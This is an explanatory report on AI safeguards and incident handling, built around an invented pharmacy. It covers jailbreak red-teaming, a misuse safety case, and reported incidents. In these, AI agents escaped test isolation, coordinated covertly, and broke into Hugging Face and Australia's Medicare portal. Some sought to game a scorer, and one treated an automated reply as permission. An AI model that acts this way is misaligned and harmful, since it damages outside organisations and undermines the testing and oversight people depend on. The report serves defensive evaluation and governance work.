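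Davies calls time a rough measure, because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and it falls to almost nothing for anyone who copies a finished attack. He attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, and says more capable models are only slightly harder to break. Companies have concentrated on subjects such as biological weapons, so ten minutes is probably the better estimate of how long it would take to break the safeguards against abuse of a pharmacy's medicines service.

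### Turning effort into a safety case

Six hours is hard to interpret without comparing it to how long an abuser would be willing to spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could make that comparison in a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Their developer is hypothetical. Its assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and the developer has to show that the added risk stays below a threshold *T*. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The argument has three main claims:

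- The assistant can push the risk above *T* only by helping novices along one known path to harm.
- On that path, the guardrails and the developer's procedures keep the risk below *T*.
- The guardrails stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

The second claim needs the most support. The developer must show that its tests do not understate the risk over the coming month, that the forecast is below *T*, and that it can correct a dangerous deployment within that month.

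To measure how much the guardrails slow an abuser down, the developer works through five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the path, and keep it from the people building the guardrails.
2. The red team tries to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with an unguarded model's answer.
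3. For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent.
4. Red-teamers keep their accounts when they would have lost them, since constant bans would interrupt the test. The developer adds a time penalty instead, based on how long a second team needs to get a new account.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them into a trend.

The test result is cautious only if the red team is better than the abusers at evading the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people with a record of doing this, pay them well for success, and give them at least as much information as an abuser could get. The red team's members should own no shares in the company, because shareholders gain when the model passes.

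### Comparing risk with and without the assistant

The next part of the method, called an uplift model, estimates what the assistant adds to a risk that already exists. The added risk is the yearly damage with the guarded assistant minus the yearly damage with no assistant at all. For each situation,

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* days succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long abusers persist before giving up. The integral is simply the average chance of success. (The paper's printed formula for the situation without an assistant contains the curve for an unguarded one, evidently by mistake.)

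Guardrails change only *p*(*t*). If an abuser needs *r* requests and could make *Q* a day to an unguarded assistant, the work takes *r*/*Q* days. Evading the guardrails adds *E*(*r*) days, which is what the red team measured. So

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

In other words, the abuser gets just as far but takes longer, and more abusers give up on the way.

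This calculation uses invented numbers. Every year 100 people set out to get strong painkillers from the invented pharmacy by fraud, and each success does $10,000 of damage. The red team finds that having to evade the guardrails doubles the time the fraud takes.

| How long the abuser persists | Share of abusers | Success with no assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with guardrails |
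|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 50% | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| 40 days | 30% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 80 days | 20% | 15% | 60% | 30% |
| Successes a year, from 100 attempts | | 5.5 | 26 | 10.5 |

With guardrails, 40 days of effort give the same chance of success as 20 days without them, so 10% appears in both columns. The 3% assumes that ten days with an unguarded assistant would also give a 3% chance. The guarded assistant adds five successes a year, or $50,000 of damage, compared with the 20.5 successes and $205,000 an unguarded one would add. If the pharmacy has set its limit at $60,000, the assistant passes.

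Only the doubling of the time comes from the red-team test. In the paper's method, experts estimate how many people try, how long they persist, how much damage they do and how often they would succeed without the assistant. Tests of the unguarded model inform the estimate of how much it helps, but that estimate also needs judgement. If 200 people try instead of 100, the added damage in the example doubles to $100,000 and the assistant fails, even though the guardrails are unchanged.

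Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it treats each attempt as independent and assumes that abusers make the same requests in the same order with or without guardrails. A developer can still choose values that err on the side of caution. The model's advantage is that anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several options. A developer could also argue that its AI model is too weak to help abusers, or that better defences elsewhere would contain the harm.

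### When a guardrail fails after release

A safety case can go out of date in a day if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, so the hypothetical developer keeps its red team searching the internet and black markets for new attacks after release. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden and complete failure of the guardrails. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because a novice still needed a long time to do the work, so a one-month deadline for repairs was fast enough.

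The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more abusers. That looks optimistic, since people who would never have searched for a jailbreak may try an easy one they come across.

The deadline also makes sense only for slow harms. At the invented pharmacy, the former partner can cancel the epilepsy medicine in one conversation. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem. A pharmacy can't rely on a repair team against them, so it needs protection that works before anyone notices the attack, such as the undo period for cancellations.

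### Models that recognise a test

The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues defended this assumption partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That argument looks weaker now, especially for agents.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack systems outside the scope of a security exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

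Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

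AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. A model that detects signs of a simulation might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because no real person can be harmed, so the 29.2% figure could be too low or too high. AISI says only that similar behaviour outside a simulation is possible.

The hypothetical pharmacy can check for this problem by testing the assistant on real past conversations, with the names removed, as well as on ones its testers wrote. If the assistant fails much more often on the real ones, the testers' conversations are either unrepresentative or easy for it to recognise as tests. The pharmacy can also search the model's reasoning, where the provider makes it available, for remarks about being in a test, though finding none would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't recognised one.

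### The Hugging Face break-in

A test can also cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and put the agents in an environment without direct internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

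OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

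A flaw in the test triggered much of this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for a way to get a passing score without solving it.

The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to work out the answers but expected the scorer to check their method. As far as METR could tell, the scorer made no such check, which would mean the agents attacked a real company to get around an obstacle that didn't exist.

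### The warnings OpenAI missed

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the break-in. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the ExploitGym test. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop.

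On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared internal service and it went down. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On 8 July agents reached the internet again.

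They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed some of Hugging Face users' private data. Elsewhere, they misused an account at a second company and an application run by a customer of a third. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

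Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, after another internal alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. Each time, staff seem to have dealt with the immediate technical fault. Nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected the incidents and asked why the agents kept trying to get out.

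OpenAI says its expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says the instructions and software it uses for customers can reduce agents' tendency to attack outside systems in this test more than a hundredfold. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after studying this attack, so they are weak evidence of how well the guardrails would work against another one.

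METR's account is more independent, though not completely. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the records. They stand by their findings but admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The early warnings and OpenAI's response were mostly outside the investigation's scope, so that part of the story relies on OpenAI's own account.

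### Other tests that reached real systems

Help Net Security reports that later in July, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own security tests. Someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment and left it connected to the open internet. AISI's list of similar incidents includes one from its own testing and one in which a Meta model reportedly hacked another company.

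A configuration error can also distort a test result without hurting anyone. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research section in every completed run. But a settings error let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the task easier than AISI intended. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

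The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. A test environment that contained an older model may therefore not contain a newer one, so a team should check it again whenever the model changes.

### Rules for a safe test

These incidents suggest some rules for the invented pharmacy's own tests:

1. Use made-up customers and a copy of the ordering system that can't send a parcel, and block every route to live systems and the internet. OpenAI had blocked direct access, but its agents got out through a shared service.
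2. Before the first run, have someone who didn't build the test environment try to get out of it.
3. Switch off only the guardrail under test. A team that wants to know what the model does without its filter can still monitor the agent and limit what it can reach.
4. Remove impossible tasks, or give full marks for reporting that a task is impossible. Otherwise the test rewards an agent only for finding a way around it.
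5. Write down in advance which events end the test, such as any contact with an outside system. Let the person on call stop it without asking a manager.
6. After a stop, find out why the agent tried to get out before restarting. If the team repairs only the hole it used, the agent may look for another.
7. Limit who can read the details of a successful attack until the repair is in place, because a red team's best result is also useful to an abuser.

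The more thoroughly a team follows the first rule and separates a test from the real world, the more signs it leaves that the test is not real. AISI accepted this with Astra because it would otherwise have risked an attack on somebody else's software. The pharmacy can leave fewer signs by using its real software, real medicine names and ordinary customer histories for invented people. It should test dangerous actions only in the copy, and check the assistant's behaviour in live use by reading past conversations.

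## Responding to incidents and reporting them

Some faults and abuse will get past every test. How much harm they do depends partly on how quickly the deployer acts and whom it tells. A pharmacy should decide both in advance, because the staff on duty will have little time to argue about them during an incident.

### What to do after something goes wrong

Suppose an update to the invented pharmacy's assistant wrongly cancels 60 repeat orders before a customer rings to ask where her tablets are. The staff could work through seven steps:

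1. Contain the harm. Switch off cancellations, leave the rest of the assistant running, and restore the orders.
2. Preserve the records. Copy the conversations, the assistant's instructions and permissions, the model's version number and the ordering system's log, and suspend automatic deletion.
3. Decide which kind of failure it was, using the five questions about purpose, intent, design, foresight and prevention.
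4. Repair the cause, and search the records for other people it affected.
5. Tell those harmed what happened and what they should do now.
6. Report the incident to the provider and to any regulator that requires it.
7. Change the list of likely harms, and add a test that would have caught this one.

These steps overlap, and the pharmacy shouldn't wait until it knows the cause to call its customers. If the 60 customers have between 0 and 30 days of tablets left, spread evenly, about two run out each day. If the pharmacy spends ten days finding the cause first, about 20 will have run out before it calls.

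Records are best saved before the repair, which can destroy them. Once the team has restored the old version, it may be unable to reproduce the fault. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators need organisational records, such as those showing who approved a change and which safeguards were in place.

Sidhu and colleagues also propose a report form suited to the first day of an incident. Reporters describe what the system did separately from what may have caused it, and can mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They add the remaining details in follow-up reports.

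People are often the first to notice an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automatic monitors reported the rest. The pharmacy's telephone staff therefore need a quick way to pass on any complaint that suggests a fault.

### Where abuse needs different handling

Suppose thieves caused the missing deliveries by changing the addresses on 60 accounts. Locking the accounts one by one would warn the thieves, so the pharmacy could instead hold the parcels in the warehouse while it looks for the rest of the affected accounts.

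Telling the victim also takes more care. For example, if a woman's former partner has cancelled her medicine, she should be told by phone, because he may be reading her email.

The biggest difference is in what to publish. A full account of the faulty update helps other pharmacies check their own assistants and gives hardly anybody a new way to do harm. But imitators could learn the method from a full account of the thefts, and the thieves could learn how much the pharmacy knows. Details of the thefts should go first to people who can act on them, such as the provider, the police and other pharmacies' security staff. Customers need to know what was stolen and which signs to look for, but not the method.

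Some incidents involve both problems. A fault in one company's agent can expose a weakness in another company's website that any thief could exploit. In that case, the agent's owner can describe the fault publicly but should leave out the weakness until the website's owner has fixed it.

### Who should hold which power

The invented pharmacy should divide the work between two teams and give one person the power to stop the service:

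- The abuse team reads account records, links and suspends accounts, and calls the police when the pharmacy's written rule requires it.
- The reliability team owns the model version, the settings and the tests. It can return to the old version without asking anyone, and it writes the public reports on faults.
- The chief pharmacist can halt any function, or the whole assistant, even if the sales director objects. Her pay doesn't depend on the number of orders, and a deputy holds the same power at night.

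One desk should receive every complaint and pass it to the right team. When a thief gets past a broken check, the team that handles misuse and the team that fixes faults both have work to do, but one named person should be responsible for the case.

Restarting should be harder than stopping, as OpenAI's early restart before the Hugging Face break-in showed. At the pharmacy, the chief pharmacist should restart a function only after the reliability team has explained in writing why the fault will not recur.

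Companies' public documents say little about such powers. Sidhu and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents, and only four explicitly gave staff a way to escalate concerns. Companies may do much that their frameworks leave out, but outsiders can't hold a company to a procedure it hasn't published.

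OpenAI, one of the four, also published a policy in January that protects employees who raise concerns, including about safety (OpenAI, 2026). This protection is useful, but it doesn't let anyone stop a release. A safety role can also disappear in a reorganisation. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, lists the closure of the company's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks. If the summary is right, someone else at OpenAI needs to hold that team's powers.

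### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

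The agent first tried to get non-public data from another Australian health body and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that ministers called the impact minor.

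The response took much longer than the break-in:

| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to staff seeing it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
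| From seeing the email to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From taking the portal offline to the public announcement | 15 to 24 September | 9 days |

(Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, probably because of the time difference.)

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of billions of agent runs, which it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face. It emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September.

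OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted more facts before it spoke to those affected. He also agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff wrote to technical contacts because they had seen the situation as technical.

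By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during training, which Kwon said had let it warn New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find more incidents.

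### Which step failed

The clearest failure was OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia about the break-in. OpenAI took longer to find the break-in, but it couldn't have reported it before then. It knew by 12 August and waited at least 29 more days, during which anybody else who found the same weakness could have used it. The delay also left the harm uncontained, because OpenAI could stop its own agent but only Services Australia could take the portal offline.

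OpenAI seems to have treated the incident as a flaw to report, although its agent had already exploited the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws it discovers in other people's software, which suits a researcher who has found a flaw but not exploited it. The email described what the model had done, but it called the matter a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI hasn't said whether it was following the policy, but Kwon's explanation is consistent with that.

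Services Australia didn't notice the break-in in June, and it took four days to act on the email after seeing it. The agency had already agreed to ten recommendations from ANAO, Australia's national audit office, which had examined how it managed cyber incidents. Record-keeping worked better. OpenAI could find the two-month-old break-in only because it had kept records of its agents' runs, and Services Australia could check OpenAI's account against its own logs.

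### OpenAI's disclosure framework and Australia's response

Six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for telling the public when its models misbehave. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

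Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside organisation, have no deadline. A break-in like the one at Medicare would probably count as complex, so cases with victims outside the company could take the longest to reach the public. Kwon has promised that OpenAI will notify affected organisations at once, even with partial information, and keeping that promise would matter more than publishing quickly.

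On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident but didn't release the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The recommendation doesn't yet create a duty or set a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

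The government also plans to create a dedicated regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalties. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics.

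### What the law requires companies to report

European and American laws already require some reports, mostly about severe harm:

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Abuse or faults? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Both, if the AI system led to the harm | National regulators |
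| EU rules and code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 2 for the most severe | Both | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Both, within a narrow definition | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
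| New York's RAISE Act, for frontier developers | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Both, within the same definition | State authorities |

Sidhu and colleagues describe the definitions in the first, third and fourth rows. Article 73 covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and it includes harm that the system causes indirectly, so it can cover abuse. It applies to providers of high-risk systems. Their duties have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, so the article will probably have little effect before then.

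Fortune (2026) attributes the reporting deadlines for general-purpose models to Article 55 of the AI Act. They more likely come from the code of practice, because Article 55 only requires companies to report without undue delay.

California's definition of an incident has four parts. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which could come from abuse or a fault. The second is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can trigger a company's duty before anyone is hurt. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of it tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion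 in damage.

These definitions would probably not have covered the Medicare break-in even if it had happened in Europe or the United States. It injured nobody, the stolen statistics were not sensitive, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. A law that requires reports only after serious harm will miss many incidents that, if reported, would help prevent such harm. The invented pharmacy has no duty to report under the California or New York laws, because it doesn't develop the model, but it may have to report a dangerous mistake under medicines or data protection law.

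Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which can help where reporting duties fail. A reporting duty works only if the company notices an incident and admits that it meets the definition. An auditor can examine cases that the company closed, whether they involved abuse or faults. If someone independent had asked OpenAI in August for a list of outside systems its agents had entered, Services Australia might have heard sooner. How much an audit helps depends largely on whether the auditor can read the logs and on who sees the findings.

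The public seldom sees reports made under these laws. According to Fortune, the European Commission confirmed in September that it had received one from OpenAI about agents that took over a German wiki, but it wouldn't say when. California plans to publish only an anonymised yearly summary.

### What incident records cannot show

Collecting more reports won't by itself show whether AI is becoming safer. Sidhu and colleagues find that public databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD counts only events that caused harm. The OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) therefore does not classify a worldwide ChatGPT failure as an incident. Adding up cases from both sources means counting different kinds of events.

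Nobody has settled how to count repeated harm either. The invented pharmacy's faulty update could count as one incident or 60. If one regulator counts updates and another counts customers, the second will appear to have a far bigger problem.

The records also don't reliably show how common misuse is compared with faults. The OECD's proposed form lets a reporter choose between causes such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, while the European Commission's form mostly has open questions about what went wrong and why. Early answers may be wrong, and later corrections may never reach a public database. In the study of company filings, comparison was also difficult because the company behind the system often wasn't named in misuse cases.

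Many near misses leave no record. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of them, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. Providers and deployers may both miss harm that is spread thinly over many people. No database shows how many uses went well, so a rise in incidents could simply mean that more people are using AI.

### Whether to publish

The best argument for publishing faults is that other companies can then look for the same ones. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts. It told the Australian hearing that it had found no similar break-ins at Australian government websites. A confidential report to one regulator would probably not have prompted that search.

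Publication also lets outsiders notice what a company has withheld. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its agents' takeover of the German wiki when outside researchers found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company then acknowledged the omission and promised a reporting framework.

However, publishing a weakness helps abusers until someone fixes it. Early reports can be wrong, and a company that expects a lawsuit for every admission may stop looking for incidents. Australia may address that fear by giving companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. The protection should cover only the act of reporting, because companies that aren't held responsible for harm would have less reason to prevent it.

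Published cases can also mislead people about how common a problem is. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its six reports don't show how often its models misbehave.

Victims may also want to keep an incident quiet. After the Medicare portal went offline, a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without the agency's agreement. An agency needs some time to check its systems and contact the people affected, but an open-ended veto would let it hide its own mistakes.

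These objections mostly concern timing and detail. The hypothetical pharmacy should tell customers at risk the same day. It should also send the provider and regulators a first report, even if that report includes guesses, marked as such. After repairing a fault, the pharmacy can publish the full details. For abuse, it can publish the harm and the warning signs, but share the method only with people who need it to defend their own customers.
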